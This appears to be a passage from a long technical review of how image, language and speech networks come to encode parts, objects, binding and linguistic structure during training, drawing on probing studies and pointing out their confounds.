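Photographs don't come with the hidden tree of a synthetic dataset, so people have to outline wheels, ears and other parts by hand. Around 2016, two groups used such outlines to find out which parts image networks respond to. One group studied only fully trained networks, and the other also studied checkpoints saved during training.

### Part detectors in finished networks

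In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested AlexNet on 105 annotated parts from 16 kinds of object. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a map of how strongly it responds at each location. The researchers treated every local peak in this map as a guess that a given part was there. The image region that produces a peak is square and often much larger than the part, so they fitted a linear regression to convert it into a tighter box. A guess was correct if its box overlapped an annotated box by at least 40%, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A search algorithm then chose the combination of filters that detected each part best.

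They scored the detectors by average precision, which is close to 100 only if a detector finds nearly all instances with few false alarms. Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30 in the last convolutional layer. Large parts and parts that distinguish one object from another scored highest. For example, a horse's torso scored 72.3, while its ear scored 6.6.

Some of the high scores probably come from the method. First-layer filters cover only 11 × 11 pixels, yet one of them scored 73.0 for the body of a bottle. The researchers had cropped each image to the object, and the regression used the position of the peak within the crop. Because a bottle's body fills most of the crop, the regression could draw a good box around it without a filter that responds to bottles. The comparison didn't include an untrained network, which would have shown how much the regression can do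 by itself.

The table shows the average score over all parts for AlexNet trained on three tasks. The object-detection network had first learned to classify images.

| Training task | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Image classification | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Scene recognition | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

Scores rise with depth except in the scene network, where they barely change. This fits the idea that a network learns units that help with its task, since water and sky are better evidence for a beach than ears or wheels. Parts that mattered more for recognising an object also tended to have better detectors (a correlation of 0.65).

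### Counting detectors during training

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each filter with 1,197 labelled concepts, including 234 parts and 584 objects. They marked the 0.5% of locations where the filter responded most strongly across the dataset, and measured how much these overlapped the pixels labelled as each concept. A filter counted as a detector for the concept it overlapped most, provided that overlap exceeded 4%.

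They applied this test to checkpoints of an AlexNet that was learning to classify scenes. Part and object detectors both began to appear in its last convolutional layer at about step 10,000. With 256 images per step, that is roughly one pass through the training data, and 3% of the full training run. The counts therefore give no evidence that parts came first. Filters also did not go through a stage of detecting textures or materials before becoming part or object detectors.

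*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, followed six filters individually. One was already detecting snowy mountains at step 2,446. Two others detected roads at first, and later one became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. The *Network Dissection* project page describes such changes as a move from visually simple concepts to more complex ones. But a road is not part of a car or an airplane, so these changes don't show a part being detected before its whole.

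This appears to be the only published test that uses part annotations at successive checkpoints of an image network, and it is coarse. The network was trained on scenes, the task that produced the weakest part detectors in the other study. People who labelled the filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet found 114 for objects and only 16 for parts. Each filter also gets only one label, so a filter that responds to dogs' heads counts as a detector for "dog" or "head", but not both.

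The overlap rule also excludes some concepts because of their size. Suppose a filter marks 0.5% of all pixels and eyes cover 0.01%. Even if the marked area includes every eye, the overlap is only 0.01/0.5, or 2%, which is below the cut-off. By the same calculation, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't pass either.

Counting filters can also miss information that a linear probe would find. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations of a trained layer at random, which mixes the filters together, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation does not affect what a linear probe can decode. If *Q* is the rotation, *h* the activation and *w* the probe's weights, then

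$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w\cdot h,$$

so a probe with rotated weights gives exactly the same scores. A single filter is itself a linear probe in which all weights but one are zero. The appearance of a detector therefore shows that a concept has become linearly decodable by that step, but the concept may have been decodable much earlier. No published study seems to have fitted linear probes for annotated parts and for the objects that contain them at successive checkpoints.

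### Individual neurons and principal components

*Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) gives another reason why individual filters may hide the order of learning. Chen and Bonner trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then computed the principal components of the finished networks' activations, which are directions in activation space ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and projected the activations from every epoch onto these fixed directions.

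The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance developed gradually, and some were still changing in the last epochs. This order matches the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which a network learns strong modes first. Individual neurons did not divide into early and late groups, as one would expect if each neuron mixes many components and its development averages over fast and slow ones.

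But a component that settles late can still become decodable early. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along a strong component and 0.5 along a weak one. If the strong component is still 5 degrees from its final direction, tilted towards the weak one, it adds about 100 × sin²(5°), or 0.76, to the variance measured along the weak direction. This exceeds the weak component's own variance, so the projection would look wrong even if a fresh linear probe could separate the two. Principal components also have no labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the early ones encode parts, objects or something else.

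### How much computation does a feature need?

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of features over training. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer by approximating each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with no negative weights. A feature's value *z* for an image is the weight of its direction.

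Their measure of complexity asks how early in the network's sequence of layers a linear probe can predict *z*. It uses the usable information that Xu and colleagues defined, averaged over *n* layers with activations *A*₁ to *Aₙ*:

$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal V}(A_\ell \to z).$$

For the linear probes in this study, the usable information equals the variance of *z* multiplied by *R*², the share of that variance the probe explains. If *z* has a variance of 1, the complexity *K* is 1 minus the average *R*² across layers. In a network with four layers, a feature with *R*² values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 has a complexity of 0.125. A feature with values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 has a complexity of 0.65, because the network must do most of its computation before a probe can read it.

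To measure timing, Fel and colleagues kept the layer fixed and averaged over epochs instead. Their "time to decode" score is high if a linear probe on the penultimate layer can predict the feature only late in training. The score's correlation with complexity was close to 0.5, so complex features tend to appear later, but complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing.

Part of this correlation may not come from learning. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50, so a colour feature would count as both simple and early even if training had added nothing. Both scores also multiply *R*² by the variance of the feature, so any differences in variance would push them in the same direction, though Fel and colleagues expect most variances to be close to 1. Since the features come from the finished network, the study leaves out any that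 the network learned and later lost.

Simple and complex features also develop differently across the network. At each residual connection, Fel and colleagues measured the similarity between the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features and two signals: the copied input and the block's newly computed output. For simple features, the copy already held nearly all the information after the third block, and later blocks mostly passed it on. Complex features built up gradually in both the copy and the new output.

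After the first epoch, the features that contributed most to the network's decisions were no simpler than the others, but they were clearly simpler by the end of training. Average complexity across all features rose quickly and then levelled off, while the most important 1% became simpler, which means that probes could read them at earlier layers. However, Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the top 1% may have become simpler because the network came to rely on different features, rather than because the same features became readable earlier.

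In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features across layers and epochs in image transformers. They too found that features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones, mostly early in training. Deeper layers also settled sooner than shallow ones, so the order of the layers doesn't reliably indicate the order of learning. Their features come from a token that summarises the whole image, so they don't show when individual patches begin to encode parts.

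### Simple wholes and complex parts

These results support "simple before complex" much better than "parts before wholes". When Fel and colleagues grouped their features, the simplest groups included sky, sea, grass and lines, while the most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs. A green field can fill most of a photograph and be easy to detect from its colour, whereas an eye is a small part, but detecting it depends on the arrangement of several curves. If complexity predicts timing, the field should become decodable before the eye.

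But fields don't contain eyes, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether a network learns cats before cats' ears. It might recognise cats by their fur, since convolutional networks often favour texture over shape. The groups also come from an informal inspection of 30 of the 150 clusters, and Fel and colleagues don't report separate timings for the groups.

### Parts and categories in DINO-style training

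DINO trains an image transformer without labels. A "student" network receives one crop of a photograph and learns to match a "teacher" network's output for another crop. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. The usual recipe uses two large crops and eight small ones. Its successor, DINOv2, adds a patch objective called iBOT, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for masked patches.

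Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, retrained such networks on ImageNet with different ingredients removed. They used two tests, neither of which requires fitting a probe. To measure whole-image recognition, they gave each test image the most common category among its ten most similar training images. To test parts, they took a marked point on one object, such as the tip of a cat's ear, and looked for the most similar patch in a photograph of another object of the same kind. A match was correct if its distance from the corresponding point was within 10% of the image's longer side.

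| Training | Category accuracy (%) | Correct part matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2: two large and eight small crops, with iBOT | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| The same without iBOT | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| Two large crops only | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| One large and eight small crops | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| One crop with four different colour treatments | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| Large crops from two photographs of one category | 31.0 | 7.3 |
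| iBOT only | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Two large crops of the same photograph are enough to produce most of the part matching. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that part matching comes from aligning different views of one object, and that iBOT can refine it but not create it. These findings may depend on scale, because they trained on far fewer images than the original DINOv2 did.

The table also shows that a network that is better at recognising categories can be worse at matching parts. The network trained with one large crop and eight small ones was twice as accurate on categories as the network trained on colour treatments, but only about half as good at matching parts. Learning to give two cats similar outputs also did little to help a network match their ears. A single scale of how much a network has learned therefore can't describe both abilities, and one may well develop ahead of the other.

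Sunagad and colleagues plotted category accuracy against part matching at successive checkpoints and used the plot to choose a network size. The plot starts at epoch 10, which is probably too late to show which ability appeared first. In Chen and Bonner's ResNet-50, the strongest components were almost complete after a single epoch.

Tests based on similarity can also miss information that the activations contain. According to *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 do much worse than the original DINO when an algorithm groups patches into objects by their similarity, because a few directions hold most of the variance and dominate the comparison. Scaling those directions down raised a small DINOv2 network's score at picking out the main object in videos from 23.7% to 69.6%, with no further training. A low score on such a test at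 some checkpoint could likewise mean that the network already encodes the object but other directions mask it.

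## Do image networks encode which patches belong to one object?

A trained probe can learn which directions of the activations to compare, unlike an algorithm that groups patches by similarity. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the activations of two patches whether they belong to the same object. These probes test binding directly because their training labels specify object membership.

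The images came from ADE20K, a set of scene photographs in which annotators outlined the objects. Each image has 1,369 patches, and the researchers sampled 64 at a time to form pairs. Most pairs lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

### Four ways to compare two patches

In every design, the order of the two patches makes no difference. The first three probes turn the score into a probability with the sigmoid function.

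| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear | *w*·*x* + *w*·*y* + *b* |
| Diagonal quadratic | *w*₁*x*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂*y*₂ + … + *b* |
| Full quadratic | *x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*, with *W* symmetric |
| Pointwise | *p*·*q*, where *p* = softmax(*W_c x* + *b*) and *q* = softmax(*W_c y* + *b*) |

The diagonal probe multiplies each entry of *x* by the same entry of *y*. The full quadratic probe can multiply any entry of one by any entry of the other:

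$$x^{\top}Wy = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} W_{jk}\,x_j\,y_k.$$

The pointwise probe first assigns each patch to a category or a numbered object, and then computes the probability that the two assignments agree.

The linear probe did much worse than the quadratic ones because it adds a score for one patch to a score for the other, and such a sum cannot express whether two patches belong to the same object, as the two-slot example showed. The gap is therefore not evidence about the network. Suppose one entry of the activation were 1 on every patch of a car and −1 on every patch of a bicycle. The product of two patches' entries would be 1 for the same object and −1 for different objects, so the diagonal probe would be perfect, but the linear probe would still fail. At best, the linear probe can learn that some patches, such as those showing sky, belong to large objects and so match their partners more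 often.

The gap would appear even if each patch encoded its object linearly, as in the car and bicycle example, though Li and colleagues infer from it that sameness is "a quadratic representation".

From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the full quadratic probe outperformed the pointwise probe for object categories, so the activations distinguish some objects of the same category. It also outperformed probes that learn only a threshold on the similarity of two activations or on the next layer's attention scores. Its lead over the diagonal probe suggests that the information is spread over many combinations of activation entries. Its lead over the pointwise probe for individual objects is harder to interpret, because a label such as "object 3" refers to unrelated objects in different photographs, which makes that probe's task awkward.

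### Does the training objective matter?

Li and colleagues then fitted quadratic probes to every layer of several image transformers. The table gives the best layer of each large network, with depth from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last). CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| Network | Peak accuracy (%) | Depth of peak |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 0.39 |
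| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| Masked autoencoder | 76.3 | 0.13 |

The masked autoencoder scores less than 4 points above the majority baseline and below the 77.2% that the researchers obtained with a single cut-off on the distance between patch embeddings. They conclude that networks acquire binding through particular training objectives, not from the transformer architecture alone.

The paper doesn't report an untrained baseline, so the masked autoencoder has to serve as a substitute. Its score shows that neither the architecture nor the probe guarantees a high score, which matters because a full quadratic probe on activations with 1,024 entries has more than half a million free weights. The ranking of training objectives is less certain because the networks also differ in their training data and in how they received the images. DINOv2 processed each photograph whole, while CLIP received it as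 separate crops, so CLIP's attention layers could not connect patches in different crops.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found the same weakness on COCO, another set of photographs with outlined objects. The AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, for a masked autoencoder and 0.85 for CLIP. But Singal probed only one layer per network, and in the earlier study the masked autoencoder's accuracy peaked much closer to the input than the other networks' accuracy did.

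Artificial images give a different ranking. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, placed two identical blobs a few pixels apart and fitted the same kind of quadratic probe. Always giving the more common answer would be right 50.1% of the time. The probe was 99.0% accurate on the masked autoencoder, 98.7% on DINOv2, 95.5% on networks trained on ImageNet labels, and about 91% on the original DINO and CLIP. These networks were smaller than the ones in the table above, but size seems unlikely to explain why the masked autoencoder moved from last place to first. Training on masked patches evidently allows a network to encode which patches form a simple, isolated shape, but it may not provide an accessible code for objects in cluttered photographs.

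*Teaching Matters* (2022) had already found that the attention maps of masked autoencoders could match the main object in an image about as well as DINO's. Such a map can separate an object from its background without separating two objects from each other. The conference abstract of the original study, *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, lists masked autoencoders among the networks in which binding "emerges reliably", but the current abstract calls their binding "markedly weaker".

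Tartaglini and Lepori also tested how much the blobs' outlines contributed. They rotated each blob's patches or shuffled them within the blob's area, which broke the outline but kept the patches' contents. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points, to between 81% and 87%. Continuous outlines therefore help, but most of the accuracy doesn't depend on them. Because the two blobs stayed in separate places, a probe could still use position.

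The outline signal seems to come partly from particular attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information between patches. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended more strongly to a neighbouring patch when a curve continued across the border. Two untrained networks had no such heads beyond the first layer. Replacing the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average usually reduced accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Tartaglini and Lepori describe this evidence as positive but preliminary, and they did not fit same-object probes to the untrained networks.

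### Editing the same-object signal

Li and colleagues also intervened on layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They multiplied each patch's activation by the probe's matrix *W* to get what they call the patch's binding vector. In one experiment, they shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image. In the other, they used the annotators' outlines to move each vector towards the average for its object.

They then retrained linear classifiers to label each patch by category ("semantic" segmentation) or by individual object ("instance" segmentation). The scores measure how much the predicted and annotated regions overlap. The last column is DINO's training loss, where lower is better.

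| Edit | Semantic (%) | Instance (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Shuffle half the vectors | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| Shuffle all the vectors | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Move halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 | – |
| Replace with the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

The paper's abstract presents the damage from shuffling as evidence that binding serves the training objective, but its limitations section states that the study does "not establish a causal relationship between object binding and downstream task performance". The more cautious statement fits the data better. The researchers retrained the classifiers after every edit, so the segmentation scores measure what information remained in the activations rather than what the pretrained network relied on. The gains from averaging are unsurprising because the annotators' outlines supply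 part of the answer.

The rise in DINO's loss is better evidence, since it involves the pretrained network's own computations. But the binding vectors probably also carry information about what each patch shows, because replacing them completely with the object's average slightly lowered the semantic score. Shuffling the vectors would damage that information too. To isolate the effect of binding, the study would have needed to shuffle an equally large but unrelated part of the activations for comparison.

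### Binding weakens with distance

Two identical patches in one image differ only in position, so a transformer needs position information to tell them apart. Li and colleagues gave DINOv2-Large an image with identical red cars. The probe increasingly separated the cars up to the middle layers, then increasingly grouped them as one object in later layers. Patch coordinates also became harder to decode late in the network.

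Position could also inflate a same-object probe's accuracy. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could do well by linking neighbours. Singal therefore measured how the probe's probability of "same object" changes with distance *d*, in patches, for pairs that do belong to one object. The results fit the curve

$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

The first term shrinks with distance at a rate set by λ, and the curve levels off at *c*. For DINOv3 on COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* was about 0.43. The first term falls to 37% of its starting value over 5.5 patches and to about 7% over 15. The measured probability dropped from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. CLIP had a similar curve, with a λ of 7.6 and a *c* of 0.42.

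Larger objects contain more distant pairs of patches, so Singal repeated the measurement on ADE20K within bands of object size. In objects of 8 to 16 patches, the probability fell from 0.74 for pairs up to 3 patches apart to 0.57 for pairs 15 to 22 apart. In objects of at least 64 patches, it fell from 0.74 to 0.52. The curves for the size bands nearly coincide, so distance explains most of the drop in accuracy on same-object pairs from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for the largest.

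The decline appeared with three kinds of probe. One was the full quadratic probe, and another was a small nonlinear network. Singal calls the third "linear", but its score is

$$w\cdot(x\odot y) + b,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. It is linear in the products of the two activations, not in the activations themselves. This makes it the same as the diagonal quadratic probe of Li and colleagues, and its success doesn't conflict with the failure of their linear probe.

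Singal concludes from the agreement among probes that the decline is a property of the network's representation. However, the size of the decline varied considerably between probes. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs was 0.19 with the full quadratic probe and 0.44 with the small network. Singal also trained all three probes on balanced numbers of same-object and different-object pairs without matching their distances. Any well-fitted probe could therefore learn to favour "same" for neighbouring patches and "different" for distant ones when the activations are ambiguous. Training on pairs matched for distance would show how much of the decline remains.

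### The floor and object categories

Singal expects some decline with distance, because neighbouring patches have similar activations, and puts more weight on the signal that remains at long distances. The proposed explanation is that this remaining signal reflects the object's category. If so, the probe should mistake patches from two dogs for one object more often than patches from a dog and a chair.

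The probe correctly answered "different" 12 to 13 points less often when two objects belonged to the same category. Singal then sorted pairs into bins by distance and averaged the gap across bins, which still gave 12.6 points. Binning by object size gave 13.1. A threshold on the similarity of the two activations produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance explains less than half of the probe's gap. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points after matching for size.

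Partly hidden objects seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but they also tended to be larger and more central. Matching them for size by the same method left a difference of 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. The category gap is therefore unlikely to be a product of the matching procedure.

The link between this gap and the floor is more tentative. Two patches of one object always share a category, so the curve for same-object pairs cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Singal's direct evidence, which the paper calls illustrative, is that the floor and the category gap tend to rise and fall together across four layers in each of two networks. The probe trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a floor of 0.43 means that it rates "different" as slightly more likely. Whether that still indicates binding depends on the probability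 the probe gives to different-object pairs at the same distance.

### Belonging without levels

ADE20K also outlines parts, so Singal could test pairs with one patch on a part and the other on the whole, such as a mug's handle and the mug. The probe grouped part and whole as readily as two patches of the whole, and far more readily than patches of unrelated objects. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

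The probe classifies the handle as belonging to the mug, but this does not show that the network encodes the handle as a distinct part of the mug. An object's outline normally includes its parts, so the probe's training labels already counted the handle and mug as one object. The result would be the same if the network gave every patch of the mug the same object code and had no separate code for the handle.

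Testing for levels requires two targets, "same part" and "same object", and pairs on which they disagree:

| Pair of patches | Same part? | Same object? |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the front wheel of a car | Yes | Yes |
| Front wheel and door of that car | No | Yes |
| Front wheel and rear wheel of that car | No | Yes |
| Wheels of two different cars | No | No |

If a network encoded only objects, a probe could predict the last column but not the middle one. The pair with two wheels of one car is especially useful because it tests for more than the object and the kind of part ("wheel"). If the network encoded only those two things, a probe could tell a wheel from a door, but not the front wheel from the rear one. The patches in each kind of pair would also have to be similar distances apart, since patches of one wheel are closer together than patches of two. The models of Karimi Mamaghan and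 colleagues have explicit part and object levels, but they located too few annotated parts to show whether ordinary image transformers have such levels.

### From patches to features

Grouping patches still leaves open whether the network encodes which features go together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a feature list *F* and an object list *O* for each scene. For an activation *Z*, they measure what it reveals about the objects beyond the features:

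$$I(O;Z\mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

The subtraction works because the object list determines the feature list. In the earlier apple and pear example, the two scenes have the same features. If the scenes are equally likely, a representation that lists only features carries zero bits about which scene it is, while one that binds colours to fruit carries one bit.

Using probes, Huang and colleagues found that in scenes with several objects, the token summarising the whole image encoded less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch activations encoded almost all of it. The patch probe used a simplified form of attention, so it could gather information from many patches and may have done some of the combining itself. As with composites on the masked boards, how much a probe recovers depends on which activations it reads.

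### What happens during training?

All these binding results compare finished networks or layers within them. No published study appears to have fitted same-object probes at successive checkpoints, though two come close, so the training step at which binding becomes decodable is unknown.

In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained with 16 methods that use no labels. Every 10 epochs, they fitted linear probes to predict the category of each patch. With every method, the probes' accuracy peaked before the end of training, while classification of whole images kept improving. For DINO, the overlap score on one set of photographs fell from 56.3% at an earlier checkpoint to 45.8% at the final one. They also trained and tested DINO on the same images and still found a decline of 4 points, so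 a mismatch between datasets is not the cause.

These probes predict "car" for every patch of two adjacent cars, so they don't measure binding. But if binding also peaks and declines, ranking finished networks by binding could partly reflect when each one's training stopped.

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* tracked something closer to binding. It compared two small transformers, trained for 100 epochs, that differed only in whether they also had to predict masked patches. An algorithm then grouped patches by similarity to find an object in each photograph. From epoch 10 onwards, the network that also predicted masked patches was worse at finding objects at every measurement, and it finished 5.6 points behind. However, it recognised whole images more accurately (69.7% against 66.3%).

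This is a curve for similarity, not for decodability. Suppose training stretches some directions of the activations, so that *x* becomes *Mx* for an invertible matrix *M*. The similarities between patches change, but a full quadratic probe can compensate:

$$(Mx)^{\top}\big(M^{-\top}WM^{-1}\big)(My) = x^{\top}Wy.$$

Fitting a new quadratic probe at every checkpoint, including step 0, would show whether the patch objective makes objects harder to decode. Adding a same-part probe would show whether the network distinguishes a car's two wheels before or after it distinguishes one car from another.

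## In what order does linguistic structure become decodable?

In language, speech sounds form words, words form phrases, and phrases form sentences. A separate program splits text into tokens before a network trains on it, so the network doesn't have to find the smallest units itself. A network trained on speech recordings receives a continuous signal and has to learn where one sound or word ends and the next begins.

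Researchers have probed checkpoints of language networks since at least 2019, but many of their probes target labels that don't describe part-whole structure. The label "noun", for example, gives a word's kind but not the phrase it belongs to. Phrase labels and dependency trees come closer. A phrase label marks a group of words as, say, a verb phrase. A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies or completes, so in "the red car stopped", "red" attaches to "car" and "car" attaches to "stopped". A word and all the words attached to it, directly or through other words, usually form a phrase.

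### Grammar before facts

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words, for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. They fitted linear probes for parts of speech, short phrases, names and dependency links. The first 20% of training produced 97% of the overall improvement on these probes. The network learned factual and commonsense knowledge more slowly. The researchers tested this knowledge by masking a word, such as a person's occupation, and checking whether the network restored it. On most of these tests, the network took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. On some reasoning tests, such as comparing the sizes of two objects, it was no better than guessing.

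The probes in this comparison use activations and the fill-in tests use outputs, so facts might seem to be learned slowly only because outputs lag behind activations. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a lag in the language model Pythia-6.9B. The paper uses sentence openings like "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". By step 512, a linear probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, even for nouns outside the probe's training data, but the network's choice of verb was still at chance. The network's final matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for each token, was not yet trained to use this information.

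But the lag was largest at the start of training, so it probably doesn't explain why facts took so long in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues also tested grammar through the network's outputs, checking whether it gave a correct sentence a higher score than one with the wrong verb form. Scores on many of these tests rose as quickly as probe accuracy did, so the gap between grammar and facts seems real.

It is less clear that words come before phrases. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) trained RoBERTa on a smaller collection of text and probed it over 200 epochs. Scores for parts of speech, phrase labels and dependency trees all came close to their best within 30 to 60 epochs. Scores for names and semantic roles (who did what to whom) kept improving after that. The researchers conclude that the network learns simple tasks before complex ones. But names usually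 cover only a few words and still came later than whole dependency trees, so the order doesn't follow the size of the unit.

At closely spaced early checkpoints of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues fitted probes to the rows of the final matrix, which has one row per token. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the probes could decode all 35 broad word categories tested, such as nouns for animals. Token frequency and length could not explain this. Word categories and the agreement between a subject and a distant verb both become decodable very early, but the results come from different networks and different kinds of vector, so we can't tell which comes first.

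Some evidence suggests that smaller units come first. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features for suffixes and irregular plurals at early checkpoints and features for more abstract grammatical functions at later ones. In OLMo-2, the probe for single moral words had an earlier onset than the probe for combinations.

### What accuracy leaves out

Probe scores alone are a poor guide to these early stages. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) used linear probes to test five copies of BERT on nine tasks, from parts of speech to question answering. The copies started from different random weights and trained for 2 million steps. Many scores had almost stopped rising by the earliest public checkpoint, at step 20,000, so the researchers reran the first 20,000 steps and saved 29 more checkpoints per copy.

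Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. But the untrained copies already had F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms) above 60 out of 100 for parts of speech and for identifying which expressions refer to the same thing. The researchers therefore added two other measures.

The first, *description length*, treats probing as a problem of sending a message. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a probe and then whatever extra bits the receiver needs to correct the probe's predictions. The total length is

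$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{(x,y)}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma).$$

Here θ is the probe's weights, β is the distribution of weights that fitting produces, and γ is a starting distribution that favours weights near zero. The sum is the code length of the labels, and the last term is the code length of the probe.

Description length can distinguish checkpoints with the same accuracy. Suppose a probe always ranks the correct label first, but gives it a probability of 0.6 at one checkpoint and 0.95 at another. Accuracy is 100% both times, but encoding each label takes 0.74 bits at the first checkpoint and 0.07 at the second. The measure also penalises a probe that does well only with complex weights, as it might on random activations. For parts of speech, the F1 score had nearly levelled off by step 10,000, but the description length kept shrinking.

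The other measure compares the directions that two probes read. The weights of a linear probe define a subspace of the activation space. If the columns of *Q_A* and *Q_B* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span two such subspaces, the angles between the subspaces are

$$\varphi_i = \arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_A^{\top}Q_B\right),$$

where σᵢ is the *i*-th singular value. For example, a probe that reads only the first entry of an activation is at 45 degrees to a probe that adds the first two entries with equal weight.

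Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the subspace for a task turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, it was still turning by 5 to 20 degrees between checkpoints, although most F1 scores had long been stable. Accuracy curves don't show this movement because a new probe is fitted to the subspace at each checkpoint. Angles can also be used to compare tasks. The subspaces for parts of speech and dependency links overlapped strongly, most of all between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and less afterward.

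The angles for the same task were above 80 degrees between copies of BERT with different starting weights. Two random directions are typically about 88 degrees apart in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's activations. Nothing in training makes a given entry in the activations play the same role in each copy, so the copies could encode the same information despite the large angles.

The most direct evidence about unit size comes from a breakdown of the dependency task. Links that involve clauses approached their final scores at around step 100,000, later than most other links. This comparison is fairer than one between, say, names and phrases, because the task and the probe are the same. But links between clauses tend to span more words, so distance could explain the delay.

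The topic of an internet newsgroup post became decodable early, although it is a label for a very large whole. Topic probes passed 90% of their final score within 10,000 steps, about as soon as the probes for parts of speech. A single word such as "goalkeeper" can reveal the topic, much as separate leaves gave evidence about the root of an artificial tree.

### From speech sounds to sentences

Text models can't show when phonemes become decodable. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) therefore studied Wav2Vec 2.0 alongside the text models Pythia and Llama 2. Wav2Vec 2.0 learns from recordings by predicting its own encoding of masked stretches of sound.

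They used the same kind of probe at every level. It tests geometry: whether items that linguists consider similar are also close together in some subspace of the activations. Given the activations *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* of two items and a distance *dᵢⱼ* from linguistic theory, fitting finds the matrix *B* that minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\Big|\,\lVert (h_i-h_j)B\rVert^2 - d_{ij}\Big|.$$

The score is the rank correlation between the two kinds of distance on test data. It is 1 if both rank all pairs in the same order. The table gives the best layer's score.

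| Items | Distance between two items | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel sounds | Number of differences in how speakers articulate them | 0.75 | – |
| Nouns | Number of steps between them in WordNet's tree of categories | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Words in a sentence | Number of links between them in the dependency tree | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The vowel result is convincing because an untrained network scored only about 0.2, and networks of the same size trained on French, music or environmental sounds did worse than those trained on English. For nouns in speech, networks trained on other sounds scored between 0.04 and 0.13, so the result is not convincing. Most of the 0.10 noun score probably comes from acoustics, since words close in WordNet, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", can also share a sound.

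The networks trained on other sounds also scored fairly high on syntax, because neighbouring words are often linked in the tree. In a further check, their distances matched a simple chain of neighbouring words about as well as they matched the tree, while the English network's distances matched the tree better than the chain.

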